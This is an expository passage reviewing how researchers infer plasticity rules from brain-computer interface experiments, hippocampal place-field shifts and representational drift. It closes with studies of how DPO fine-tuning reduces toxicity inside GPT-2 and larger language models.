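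Simulations partly support this reasoning. Gurnani et al. (2026) trained recurrent networks to control a cursor using feedback about its position, then changed the readout and let only the input weights change. After 200 trials, the networks had typically recovered 90% of their lost performance for within-manifold perturbations but only 40% for outside-manifold ones, and the correlations among units had hardly changed. When only the recurrent weights could change, the difference between the two kinds of perturbation largely disappeared and the correlations changed more. The monkeys resembled the networks that learned through their input weights.

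However, Gurnani et al. also built a network whose upstream controller could send 12 independent signals instead of four. It learned both within-manifold and outside-manifold perturbations well, so upstream learning alone was not enough to produce the monkeys' difficulty with outside-manifold ones. That difficulty suggests upstream learning only if the input to the motor cortex is also restricted to a few dimensions.

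Preserved correlations are also weaker evidence against local plasticity than these simulations imply, because the simulated local learning could alter every connection in the network. A brain might change only a few connections and leave most of the correlations intact. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring the connections.

### Rewarding a mouse for the activity of one neuron

*Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports such a measurement in mice. The BCI used a single neuron in the upper layers of the primary motor cortex, the *conditioned neuron*. When its activity exceeded a threshold, a motor moved a water spout towards the mouse. The mouse got the water if the spout came within reach in ten seconds. A microscope recorded the conditioned neuron and its neighbours, typically 481 neurons in an area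 about a millimetre across.

The researchers chose a new conditioned neuron each day. It had to be fairly active already, since a silent neuron would never move the spout and the mouse would get no feedback. It also had to respond only weakly to the sound that started each trial, because otherwise the mouse could succeed without learning.

The experiment included ten mice and 78 sessions. Over the first 40 trials, which took about seven minutes, the share of rewarded trials rose by an average of 23% and the activity of the conditioned neuron roughly doubled. The activity of most neighbouring neurons changed little. In the second before the reward, the conditioned neuron's activity typically increased more than that of 86% of the neurons around it. But in a quarter of the sessions, it ranked at or below the 15th percentile, so the mice did not always single it out.

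Daie and colleagues then built two versions of a recurrent network with 100 units representing the motor cortex and ten input units representing upstream areas. Learning could change only the connections within the motor cortex in one version, and only the connections from the input units in the other. Both versions learned within tens of trials, and in both the activity of the conditioned unit increased much more than that of most other units. Even recording every neuron in the area would therefore not have shown whether the mice learned through changes within the motor cortex or in the connections from upstream areas.

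### Mapping connections with light

The two versions did differ in how their units responded to stimulation. An experimenter can measure *causal connectivity*, the influence each unit has on the others, directly or through other units, by activating one unit at a time and recording how the rest respond. In both versions, units with more strongly correlated activity also influenced each other more. But *changes* in correlation during learning predicted *changes* in causal connectivity only in the version with local plasticity. Upstream plasticity can make two units more correlated by giving them more similar inputs, without changing the connections between them.

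To make such maps in mice, Daie and colleagues gave the neurons a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate ten neurons at a time. They stimulated 100 different groups about 20 times each and measured the responses of neurons 30 to 100 micrometres away, because closer neurons might have responded to the laser itself. They calculated the strength of a connection as the average response divided by its variability across repeats. They made a map at the end of each day's session and compared maps from consecutive days, so the first day's map served as the "before" map for the second day's learning.

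| | Connectivity on one day | Change from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Correlation of activity during the task | Change in that correlation |
| Mice | 6 | 6 |
| Sessions | 18 | 12 pairs |
| Pairs of stimulated group and responding neuron | About 130,000 | About 82,000 |
| Correlation between predictor and connectivity | 0.093 | 0.061 |

Both relationships were positive and statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Daie and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with local plasticity but not with purely upstream plasticity. They add that upstream areas may still contribute.

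A correlation of 0.061 means that changes in task correlations account for less than half a percent of the variation in connectivity changes. Local plasticity could still account for a larger share of the learning, because the responses to stimulation were noisy, and noise in either measurement weakens the correlation. Simulated networks with both kinds of plasticity gave intermediate results, but comparing the mouse data with those results can't show how much of the learning was local.

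The small p-value also depends on the number of pairs. An ordinary regression treats all 82,000 pairs as independent, but the same neurons and stimulated groups appear in many pairs, and all the data come from six mice. If the data were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent pairs, a correlation of 0.061 would be borderline significant. Separate results for each mouse would make the finding easier to judge.

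The larger uncertainty is what caused the connectivity changes. Connections in the cortex may change from day to day for reasons unrelated to the task. Because connections influence correlations, such changes could produce the same positive relationship without contributing to learning. The mice also learned in minutes, but the maps were made a day apart, so the maps can't show that the connections changed during those minutes. Mapping the same neurons on consecutive days without BCI training would show how strong the relationship is when there is nothing to learn. Mapping them immediately before and after a session would narrow down when the connections changed.

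Loops between the motor cortex and other areas also complicate the measurement. The researchers measured responses over 300 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to leave the motor cortex and return, so a stronger connection from an upstream area could look like a stronger local one. Daie and colleagues simulated such a loop and pointed out that it makes input connections behave more like local connections under stimulation.

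Even with these reservations, the experiment provides a kind of evidence that the earlier recordings could not. If plasticity were purely upstream and there were no loop, the two kinds of change should be unrelated, but in the mice they were related. To test whether the local changes are necessary, researchers would have to block plasticity in the motor cortex during training without disturbing its activity.

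### Changes among neurons active before the trial

Daie and colleagues also asked which connections had changed. They expected stronger connections from neurons that were already active just before the reward to neurons that became more active at that time, including the conditioned neuron, but did not detect this. The clearest strengthening was between neurons active one to two seconds before a trial began and neurons that developed such early activity during learning. Neurons whose early activity increased also influenced the neurons around them more strongly in general.

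Before ordinary movements, this kind of activity prepares the motor cortex. It seemed to do so here too, because trials that began with more of it were shorter. But the early activity increased and the mouse's performance improved over the same session, so this correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

The researchers built a small circuit to test whether such changes could be enough. They strengthened two sets of connections by hand, from existing preparatory neurons to a few new ones and from the new ones to the rest of the circuit. The conditioned neuron had been too weakly active to move the spout, but after these changes its activity crossed the threshold. The circuit shows how a mouse could learn the task without strengthening a special path to the conditioned neuron, but the researchers designed it to reproduce the measured changes, so it doesn't show that the mice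 learned this way.

The proposal could also explain how local plasticity left the monkeys' correlations intact. If learning strengthens an existing preparatory network, most of the circuit can keep its usual patterns. It is unknown whether the monkeys learned this way, because nobody mapped their connections, and controlling a cursor with about 90 electrodes is a different task from raising the activity of one neuron.

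### Supervised or reward-based learning

Daie and colleagues' two networks both learned from an error signal, so comparing them doesn't help identify the learning rule. In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) worked out how a BCI could help identify it.

A supervised rule needs a model of how each neuron affects the outcome to assign each neuron its share of the error. When an experimenter suddenly changes the formula, the brain can't know the new one, so its model will be wrong. A supervised rule should then change activity in a direction biased towards the incorrect model. A reward-based rule doesn't need a model. If random fluctuations in the neurons' activity lead to more reward than expected, the rule adjusts the connections to make those fluctuations more likely. Individual changes are noisy, but on average they follow the true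 gradient.

Suppose two neurons used to contribute equally to the cursor's speed, and the experimenter changes the formula so that only neuron 1 counts. The cursor is now too slow. A supervised rule that still relies on the old readout raises both neurons' firing rates equally, in the direction (1, 1). A reward-based rule raises only neuron 1's rate, in the direction (1, 0). If neuron 1's rate increases by 5 spikes per second and neuron 2's by 1, the reward-based rule fits better, because the cosine of the angle between the observed and predicted changes is 0.98 for that rule and 0.83 for the supervised one.

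Activity in the motor cortex changes from moment to moment, so Portes and colleagues compare changes in its dynamics. Let **h** be the activity of all the neurons at one moment. From trials before learning, they estimate the matrix A_early that best predicts the next moment's activity from the current one, and from trials after learning they estimate A_late. The observed change at **h** is

ΔF_obs(**h**) = (A_late − A_early)**h**.

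The predicted change is ΔF_pred(**h**) = ΔW**h**, where ΔW is the change in the connections that a rule would produce. Up to a constant, and summed over trials in the middle of learning, it is

supervised: ΔW = M**εh**ᵀ

reward-based: ΔW = ΣDᵀ**εh**ᵀ.

Here **ε** is the error in the cursor's position, D is the experimenter's readout, M is the brain's internal model for assigning errors to neurons, and Σ describes how the neurons' random fluctuations vary together. (A perfect internal model would be M = Dᵀ.) The score for each rule is the average, over all recorded activity patterns, of

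ΔF_obs(**h**) · ΔF_pred(**h**) / (|ΔF_obs(**h**)| |ΔF_pred(**h**)|).

This is the same cosine as in the example. It depends only on the direction of the change, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how fast the animal learns. The rule with the higher score is the better explanation.

Portes and colleagues tested the method on simulated networks, usually with 50 units, that learned to control a cursor with one readout and then had to relearn with another. The method identified the correct learning rule when the internal model differed enough from the new readout. They then made the simulations more realistic.

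| Condition | Networks trained with the supervised rule | Networks trained with the reward-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model close to the new readout | Rules hard to distinguish | Rules hard to distinguish |
| Strong feedback from the cursor | Correct over a wide range | Method fails |
| Random fluctuations in only a few dimensions | Unreliable | Correct |
| Internal model estimated from earlier activity | Correct unless old and new readouts are very similar | Correct |

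The first condition limits when an experimenter can use the method. In a simulation where the internal model slowly improved, the rules were distinguishable early in learning but not later. The last condition matters because nobody can observe M in an animal. Portes and colleagues estimated it from how activity related to cursor movements under the old readout, and the estimate was accurate enough.

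In the two-neuron example, if both neurons always fluctuate together, a reward-based rule can't separate their effects on the reward, so it raises both. Its prediction is then (1, 1), the same as the supervised rule's. This could be a problem in a real motor cortex, where much of the variation is shared, although each neuron also has some variation of its own, which should help. In the simulated networks that learned from reward, the researchers made sure that some of the fluctuations affected the cursor, but this may not be true in a real brain.

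Recording time could be another obstacle. The simulations used 500 trials before learning and 500 after to estimate the dynamics, and the reward-based networks needed 15,000 trials in between. Sadtler and colleagues' monkeys had at most 600 trials with a new formula. Portes and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable estimate might require recording many neurons for a long time.

The method also assumes that learning changes only the connections within the recorded network. If monkeys learn a new formula mainly through changed inputs, as Gurnani et al. predict, the equations describe the wrong synapses. An experimenter would therefore have to know at least roughly where learning occurs before using this test to identify the learning rule.

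Daie and colleagues' simulations show why the rules are hard to separate in practice. When the error signal identified the conditioned unit perfectly, changes in the network were far more confined to that unit than in the mice. The researchers therefore made the signal imprecise, so that it also reached other units, and the changes spread. This model used a supervised rule with a faulty internal model, but reward-based learning with fluctuations shared between neurons would also spread changes to other neurons. The wider changes in the mice therefore don't favour either rule.

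### More than one rule in the same neuron

A single neuron may also follow more than one rule. Wright and colleagues (2025) tracked activity in the motor cortex of living mice as they learned, and found different plasticity rules in different parts of the same neuron. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of reactions, *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning*, Ignacio Morgado describes these parts as the basal dendrites, which branch around the base of the cell body, and the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the cortex. Daniel Tornero notes that a neuron can use several rules at once, depending on where each synapse is.

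This is a problem for any method that compares a neuron's overall activity with the predictions of one rule at a time. In the two-neuron example, suppose that a supervised rule at some synapses adds a change of (1, 1) and a reward-based rule at others adds (1, 0). The total change is (2, 1), which scores 0.95 for the supervised rule and 0.89 for the reward-based one. An experimenter would conclude that learning was supervised, although both rules contributed. Wright and colleagues' two rules need not be one supervised and one reward-based, since a neuron could use two local rules that together serve a single form of learning. To find out, researchers would have to record both the activity of the whole cell and what its individual synapses receive, including any error or reward signals.

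## Hippocampal codes that shift and drift

Researchers have also used changes in neural activity to identify a plasticity rule in the hippocampus, a brain region essential for memory. Neurons there change their responses while an animal explores, which provides plenty of data. But their responses keep changing for weeks even when the animal repeats a familiar task, so much of the change may not reflect new learning.

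A *place cell* is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in a certain location, the cell's *place field*. Together, the fields of many cells cover an environment. Most recordings come from the hippocampal area CA1, which receives its main input from another area, CA3. *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* describes how place fields change within a session and across days. Below, *shifting* means a field's movement from lap to lap, and *drift* means change across days.

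### Two rules for a moving place field

When a mouse runs laps in one direction, many place fields shift backwards, towards the start of the track. The traditional explanation is *spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (STDP), a Hebbian rule that strengthens a synapse if its input cell fires some milliseconds before the output cell, and weakens it if the input cell fires just after. Inputs with fields slightly earlier on the track therefore strengthen, so the output cell fires sooner on later laps.

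*Behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity* (BTSP) is a newer alternative. Its trigger is a plateau potential, a large and long-lasting voltage change in the cell's dendrites that usually comes with a burst of spikes called a complex spike. Synapses active within seconds of the plateau change strongly. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* points out that BTSP doesn't depend on the output cell's ordinary spikes, so it is not just a slower form of STDP.

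Madar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity rules driving representational shifting in the hippocampus*, tested which rule better explains how place fields shift. They reanalysed recordings from 11 mice that ran along a familiar virtual track and then a new one. For each of 2,235 fields in CA1 and 414 in CA3, they calculated the centre of the cell's activity on every lap. According to *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience*, which first reported the recordings, half of the CA1 fields shifted significantly, mostly backwards, compared with a third in CA3.

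In both of their models, the size of a weight change falls with the time Δt between the two events:

|ΔW| = A exp(−|Δt|/τ).

For STDP, A is 0.425 picoamperes (pA) of synaptic current, and a typical τ is 20 milliseconds, so the change is practically zero if an input cell fires one second before the output cell. For BTSP, A is 20 pA, and τ is 1.31 seconds for inputs before the complex spike and 0.69 seconds for inputs after it. An input one second before the complex spike gains 9.3 pA, and an input one second after it gains 4.7 pA. This asymmetry tends to move the field backwards, but a complex spike near the far edge of the field can move it forwards. BTSP only strengthens synapses in this model, so the researchers scaled all the weights after each change to keep their sum constant.

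They simulated one CA1 cell with 100 excitatory inputs, whose fixed place fields were evenly spaced along the track. The mouse ran 30 laps at constant speed. They adjusted the inputs until the cell's firing rate and field width matched those of real CA1 cells. This mattered because earlier models in which STDP shifted place fields had used higher firing rates, which produce more spike pairs and therefore more plasticity.

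| | Recorded fields in CA1 | STDP model | BTSP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of shift | Mostly backward, some forward | Backward | Both |
| Speed of shift | Wide range | Small | Wide range, without the most extreme shifts |
| Field width | Varied changes | Grows | Stable |
| Path over many laps | Often a large early shift, sometimes later jumps | Gradual | Smooth, abrupt or zigzag |

The researchers chose the BTSP model's scaling rule partly to produce a stable width, so the stable width is not evidence for BTSP. The direction, speed and path of the shifts are more informative. A single pattern, a large shift in the first few laps followed by a plateau, explained 77% of the variation in the recorded paths. After the third lap, the average squared distance from the starting point grew steadily, as in a random walk. Simulated cells without plasticity did not wander like this, so random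 firing alone can't explain the wandering.

The BTSP model also provides a simple explanation for the effect of familiarity. When 0.5% of the cell's spikes triggered plasticity, the proportion of shifting fields was similar to that on the new track. When 0.2% did, the proportion was similar to that on the familiar track, and the speed of the shifts hardly changed.

### How far this identifies the rule

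Madar and colleagues make a good case against STDP as the main cause of shifting. They varied firing rates, running speed and the size and duration of the weight changes, and they tried a version of STDP that depends on three spikes instead of two. None of these models matched the recordings. However, they all left out plastic inhibitory synapses and the hippocampus's theta rhythm, which affects when cells fire relative to one another. An earlier model that included this timing produced realistic shifting speeds. Madar and colleagues reply that the timing would mainly amplify backward shifts, so it wouldn't explain the forward or abrupt ones.

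Assuming fixed input fields could also have misled the researchers, since CA1 might inherit its shifts from CA3. When they gave the STDP model inputs that moved as CA3 fields do, more fields shifted, but still too slowly. In a separate experiment, silencing some axons from CA3 reduced the proportion of shifting fields in CA1. This shows that CA3 input contributes to shifting, but it doesn't show which synapses changed.

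The evidence for a specific form of BTSP is weaker. A second version of the model, in which BTSP itself weakens some synapses and strengthens others, led to the same conclusions without the scaling rule, so the recordings can't show which version is right. The first version also failed to reproduce the largest early shifts. To fit them, the researchers let complex spikes occur outside the place field and made them more likely just after a field appeared. They also raised A from 20 to 80 pA and shortened the second τ from 0.69 to 0.2 seconds. For CA3, they had to use a second τ of 0.02 seconds on a new track and 1.3 seconds on a familiar one. Measurements from inside CA3 cells support the nearly symmetrical rule for familiar places, but the rule for new places rests on the model's fit to the shifts.

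Interventions provide more direct evidence that BTSP exists. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* describes an experiment in which researchers injected current into a CA1 cell to evoke plateau potentials while a mouse ran on a treadmill. The cell developed a place field at about 120 centimetres. When they evoked plateaus elsewhere, it developed a field at about 10 centimetres and the first field faded. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, Grienberger and Magee (2022) studied mice learning where to find a reward. Extra place fields normally accumulate at the reward, but this largely failed to happen when the researchers inhibited an input from the entorhinal cortex that they thought triggers plateaus.

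These experiments show that plateaus can move fields, but not how often they do so naturally. *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1* reports spontaneous plateaus that altered the fields of 12 of 26 place cells. The rate of these plateaus rose from 0.003 to 0.15 per 100 spikes after the reward moved. Madar and colleagues infer up to about 0.2 triggering events per 100 spikes on a familiar track, and they cite an older measurement of 1.8 complex spikes per 100. These studies did not all count the same kind of event, and the direct measurements came from few cells, but the measured rates differ too widely to confirm the rate inferred from shifting.

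BTSP may not be the only rule involved either. *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells* examined new fields for two signs of BTSP: unusually strong activity on the first lap and a backward shift afterwards. It found 311 new fields with both signs and 58 with neither.

### Different cells on different days

Shifts within a session don't simply add up to drift across days. In the mouse recordings that Madar and colleagues reanalysed, place fields that shifted on the first day and survived to the second tended to return towards their original position. If a lasting synaptic change had caused the shift, the field should have stayed in its new place, unless something else had changed overnight.

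Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, followed thousands of CA1 cells while mice ran back and forth on a familiar track. A different subset of cells represented the track in each of ten sessions over 45 days, and any two subsets shared only about 15–25% of their cells. But the shared cells kept the same place fields, which was enough to preserve an accurate representation of the track for weeks.

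Other studies have also found a small stable core. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, about 7% of cells were active on every day of the experiment, and only a fifth of those, about 1.5% of all cells, had a place field every day. *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment* reports that 4% of cells were place-sensitive in every session over eight days. Unlike in Ziv and colleagues' mice, many cells that remained place cells had fields in new locations. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the hippocampus mostly changes which cells take part or also changes what each cell represents. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* found that the proportions of active, silent and place cells nevertheless stayed constant over six days of drift.

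Drift also occurs outside the hippocampus. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of mice that had learned to choose a direction in a virtual maze. According to *Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022), many cells had changed their preferred location by day 10, and little trace of the original code remained by day 39, yet on each day the cells' preferred locations covered the whole task. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) lists further examples from the visual cortex, the auditory cortex and the primary olfactory cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues (2021) observed drift.

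### Drift in the brain or in the measurement

Some of this change may be measurement error rather than drift. To follow a cell for weeks, software has to recognise it in images taken on different days, and it often fails. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* re-identified just over half of the cells after two weeks. If the microscope or the software misses a cell, the cell appears to have fallen silent.

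Such errors matter most when researchers count the cells that are active every day. Suppose the code never changes, but the recording misses each active cell at random on one day in five. Over ten days, only 11% of the cells (0.8 to the tenth power) would appear every day. Comparing just two days is much less sensitive to these errors, since the two days would still share most of their cells. The recording would have to miss cells far more often to reduce that overlap to 15–25%.

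The shared cells in Ziv and colleagues' study had stable fields, which is also evidence that the software didn't often mistake one cell for another. If it had, fields attributed to the same cell would have differed. But this stability doesn't show how many cells the recording missed.

Changes in behaviour can also look like drift. A mouse may still run to the end of the track and collect its water, but move faster, look elsewhere or pay less attention. The resulting change in neural activity would be real, but it wouldn't be a change in the code for the same behaviour. A University of Chicago news article about Madar and colleagues' study suggests that changing place fields record small differences between experiences, such as having coffee in a room one day and lunch there another day. On this view, some apparent drift is new memory. Climer and colleagues (2025) reported drift even in stable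 multisensory environments, so differences in the surroundings are unlikely to explain all of it.

Mice may also have several stable maps of the same track and switch between them. An experimenter who compared only two visits could mistake a switch for gradual change. Comparing many visits would help tell them apart, because an old map can come back after a switch, whereas a drifting code should become less and less like the original.

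Learning the environment better is another possible cause. *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* gives evidence against it from mice that knew two environments well. The cells changed over days, but the differences between the two maps stayed the same. If the mice had still been learning to tell the environments apart, these differences should have grown.

### Why most synaptic change may not be learning

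Synapses change constantly, which could cause drift without any new experience. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) reviewed attempts to measure how much of this change depends on neural activity. In the visual cortex of mice in an enriched environment, 15% of dendritic spines (the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses) appeared or disappeared every two days. When a drug suppressed the neurons' spikes, the figure was still 7–8%.

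Another method compares two synapses that connect the same pair of neurons. Both synapses share the same presynaptic and postsynaptic activity, so a rule that depends only on that activity should make them equally strong. In 124 such pairs from mouse cortex, the size of one synapse explained only 23–34% of the variation in the size of the other, depending on how size was measured. Across the experiments in the review, about half or more of the synaptic change seemed independent of activity.

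It seems surprising that memories can survive so much unrelated change. Raman and O'Leary assume that a second process, *compensatory plasticity*, constantly repairs the damage, and they ask how large the repairs should be. Let e be the size of the fluctuations over a short time and c the size of the repairs. If the error slopes downwards at a rate g in the direction of the repairs, the expected change in error is

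−gc + ½Q_c c² + ½Q_e e².

Q_c and Q_e measure how sharply the error curves upwards in the directions of the repairs and the fluctuations, respectively. Fluctuations are as likely to go downhill as uphill, so they have no slope term. But near a good solution most directions curve upwards, so fluctuations increase the error on average. Repairs reduce the error at first, but if they are too large they overshoot the minimum and the error rises again.

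The best size for the repairs is c = g/Q_c. If memory is neither improving nor getting worse, the expected change in error is zero, and substituting this value of c gives

c²/e² = Q_e/Q_c.

The repairs should therefore be smaller than the fluctuations whenever the error curves more sharply in the direction of the repairs. This is usually true for gradient descent, because the error tends to curve more in the steepest downhill direction than in an average direction. Suppose a memory depends on two weights, which differ from their best values by a and b, and the error is ½(9a² + b²). If fluctuations affect both weights equally, the average curvature along them is 5. If a and b are both 1, the gradient points mostly along the first weight and the curvature in the gradient's direction is about 8.9, so the best repairs are only 0.75 times as large as the fluctuations. If a is 1/9 and b is still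 1, the gradient affects both weights equally, the curvature in its direction is also 5, and the repairs should be as large as the fluctuations.

The best ratio also depends on the learning rule. With REINFORCE, which relies on random changes, the repairs have average curvature, so they should be about as large as the fluctuations. A precise approximation to gradient descent needs smaller repairs than a crude one. Raman and O'Leary tentatively suggest that a large share of activity-independent change is therefore evidence of a precise learning rule.

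That inference seems too strong. Fluctuations would also dominate if the rule were crude and the repairs were too weak. The theory describes the best balance, and nobody has shown that these circuits achieve it. Several of the measurements come from neurons in a dish, which have no obvious task to remember, as Raman and O'Leary acknowledge. They also treat activity-dependent change as repair, although activity can change synapses in ways that don't help a memory.

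Even so, the theory gives a reason to be cautious about inferring learning from synaptic change. In a circuit that is only maintaining a memory, half or more of the change can be fluctuation and the rest is repair, so none of it reflects new learning. The repairs generally don't return individual synapses to their old strengths, so the weights keep drifting even though the memory is stable.

The theory also predicts that repairs make up a larger share of the change while a circuit is learning. Raman and O'Leary propose testing this with pairs of synapses, but they write in their discussion that higher covariance within pairs means less activity-dependent plasticity. Their own review implies the opposite, since synapses controlled by the same activity should be more alike. Paired synapses should therefore match more closely in circuits that are learning.

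### A readout that follows the code

If the hippocampal code changes, the areas that receive it need a way to keep interpreting it correctly. A fixed decoder eventually fails, as it did in Braun and colleagues' simulations. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed the parietal recordings from Driscoll and colleagues' mice. They found that the drift was far more constrained than chance would predict, which helps a linear readout extract the same information for longer. But part of the drift still degraded a fixed readout, so the readout also has to change.

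Rule and O'Leary showed how a downstream neuron could adjust to drift in its inputs without an external teaching signal. Suppose the neuron receives input from ten place cells with fields in the middle of a track. Each contributes 1 to its activity there, for a total of 10. If one place cell's field moves away, the total falls to 9. The neuron is still active in the right place, so its own activity can serve as the teaching signal. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection from any other place cell whose field has recently moved to the middle. The connection from the cell whose field moved away decays because that cell no longer fires together with the neuron. Once all ten original inputs have been replaced in this way, the neuron still represents the middle of the track.

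This works only if the code is redundant and changes gradually. If all ten fields moved overnight, the downstream neuron would be silent in the middle of the track and have no signal to learn from.

In their simulations, Rule and O'Leary gave 100 encoding neurons new random tuning one at a time, enough to replace the whole code twice. With fixed weights, the downstream neuron's activity gradually faded. They then added *homeostasis*, in which a neuron adjusts its sensitivity to maintain its usual activity. This helped at first, but the neuron eventually became tuned to a random new location. Combining homeostasis with the Hebbian rule kept the tuning stable for longer, because falling activity triggered learning that favoured the neuron's existing response. The readout lasted much longer still when a group of downstream neurons shared feedback and had a stable model of how the represented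 variable normally changes.

As in the rewired licking network, the readout compensates for the changed representation, so new place fields and stronger synapses can appear even when the animal has learned nothing new.

### Whether drift identifies the learning rule

Drift could also be a side effect of continually learning other things, a possibility O'Leary emphasises in the University of Cambridge news article *Study proposes how changes in the neural code unlock brain’s ‘inner learning’*. Si and Qin tested this idea in artificial networks and asked whether the way a network protects old knowledge leaves a recognisable pattern of drift.

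They trained image-recognition networks on 20 tasks in a row, each with five categories. After every task they measured the networks' responses to the same images from the first task. They compared ordinary training with three methods that reduce forgetting. *Elastic weight consolidation* penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. *Learning without Forgetting* penalises changes to the outputs for old categories. *Experience replay* mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the new training.

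| | Earlier tasks | New tasks | Change in responses to the first task's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Quickly forgotten | Learned | Large, with loss of function |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Protected | Learned poorly | Almost none |
| Learning without Forgetting | Partly retained | Learned | Intermediate drift |
| Experience replay | Best retained overall | Learned | Gradual drift |

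With replay, later layers drifted more than earlier ones, but images from the same category stayed close together. Si and Qin found similar structure in recurrent networks that learned 18 cognitive tasks. After 17 further tasks, the average activity of the units during a trial still correlated at about 0.63 with the original, while the correlation for the time course of single units had fallen to about 0.43. Measuring only average activity would therefore have underestimated the drift.

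These differences don't show which learning rule changed the connections, because all of the image-recognition networks used stochastic gradient descent and differed only in what else the training protected. The amount of drift doesn't show how the training protected earlier learning either. Drift fell when Si and Qin combined replay with a penalty that held the first task's representation in place, as it had with elastic weight consolidation, so little drift could result from protecting either the weights or the representation. They also used a very strong weight penalty and did not match the methods for how well the networks learned, so a weaker penalty might have allowed more drift.

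The added penalty also made the networks worse at learning new tasks, although they still remembered the first one. This suggests that allowing some drift makes later learning easier. But the penalty may have restricted useful changes other than drift, and Si and Qin don't rule out a penalty that would prevent drift with less harm to new learning.

They caution that replay in their networks does not model the cellular processes behind hippocampal replay, in which cells reactivate earlier patterns of activity. For a stronger test in animals, they propose comparing the rate and structure of drift with the networks' predictions, then disrupting replay or plasticity to see whether the drift changes as predicted.

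## What fine-tuning changes inside a language model

Anyone who has the files of a language model can read every weight before and after training and calculate the model's activity for any input. Researchers have still given wrong or incomplete accounts of how training changed a model's behaviour and of what a change in its weights shows about the training. The ambiguities in the experiments on brains may therefore not come only from missing data, even though nobody can record every neuron and synapse in an animal.

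In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller set of data to change how the model behaves. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common version, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, using the original model's probabilities as a baseline. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, and a score for each answer determines how the weights change. All of these methods normally use backpropagation to carry the error to each weight, but they differ in their objectives and data.

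### How preference training makes a model less toxic

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 neurons that read from a running list of 1,024 numbers and add to it. A neuron's *key vector* **k** determines which activity **x** excites it, and its *value vector* **v** is what it adds to the list. Together, the neurons of a layer add

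Σ mᵢ**v**ᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(**k**ᵢ · **x**)

and σ is a nonlinear function. The researchers trained a linear classifier on 561,808 online comments to find the direction in the model's activity that best separates toxic from harmless text. They then selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors pointed most closely in that direction. The top ones made insults and swear words more probable.

DPO training on pairs of harmless and toxic continuations reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. But the toxic value vectors, like every other part of the model, were almost identical before and after training (cosine similarities above 0.99). The toxic neurons had become less active because small changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in their input. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons instead of removing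 them, and supported this by showing that enlarging the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons brought the toxicity back.

A researcher who looked only at the weights would have gotten the direction of this shift wrong, because most value vectors in the preceding layers had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in activity. The directions differ because an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activity, not zero. If its activity is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −1 in some direction, its contribution moves by +0.1 in that direction.

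The experiment with the seven neurons shows that they can make the model toxic, but it doesn't show that DPO made the model less toxic by quieting such neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this explanation in GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each original model, they changed only the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons, setting it to those neurons' average level after DPO. If quieting these neurons fully explained DPO's effect, this should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

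| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of the original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original model with 256 toxic neurons reset | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original model with four large groups of neurons reset | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
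| Share of DPO's effect | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

(The scores for GPT-2 differ from Lee and colleagues' partly because the two teams used different software to rate toxicity.)

The toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. Counting only the toxic neurons that directly promote toxic words reduced the share to less than 2% in each of the three larger models. Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic neurons became less active and that many small changes caused this. But they were wrong to treat this as the main reason for the change in behaviour, because most of the effect came through other paths in the network.

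Yang and colleagues themselves attribute DPO's effect to a very large number of neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxic direction than before, and most of the rest contributed more. They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative. Resetting all four groups reproduced most of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded it in two, probably because it left out the neurons that had come to contribute more to the toxic direction.

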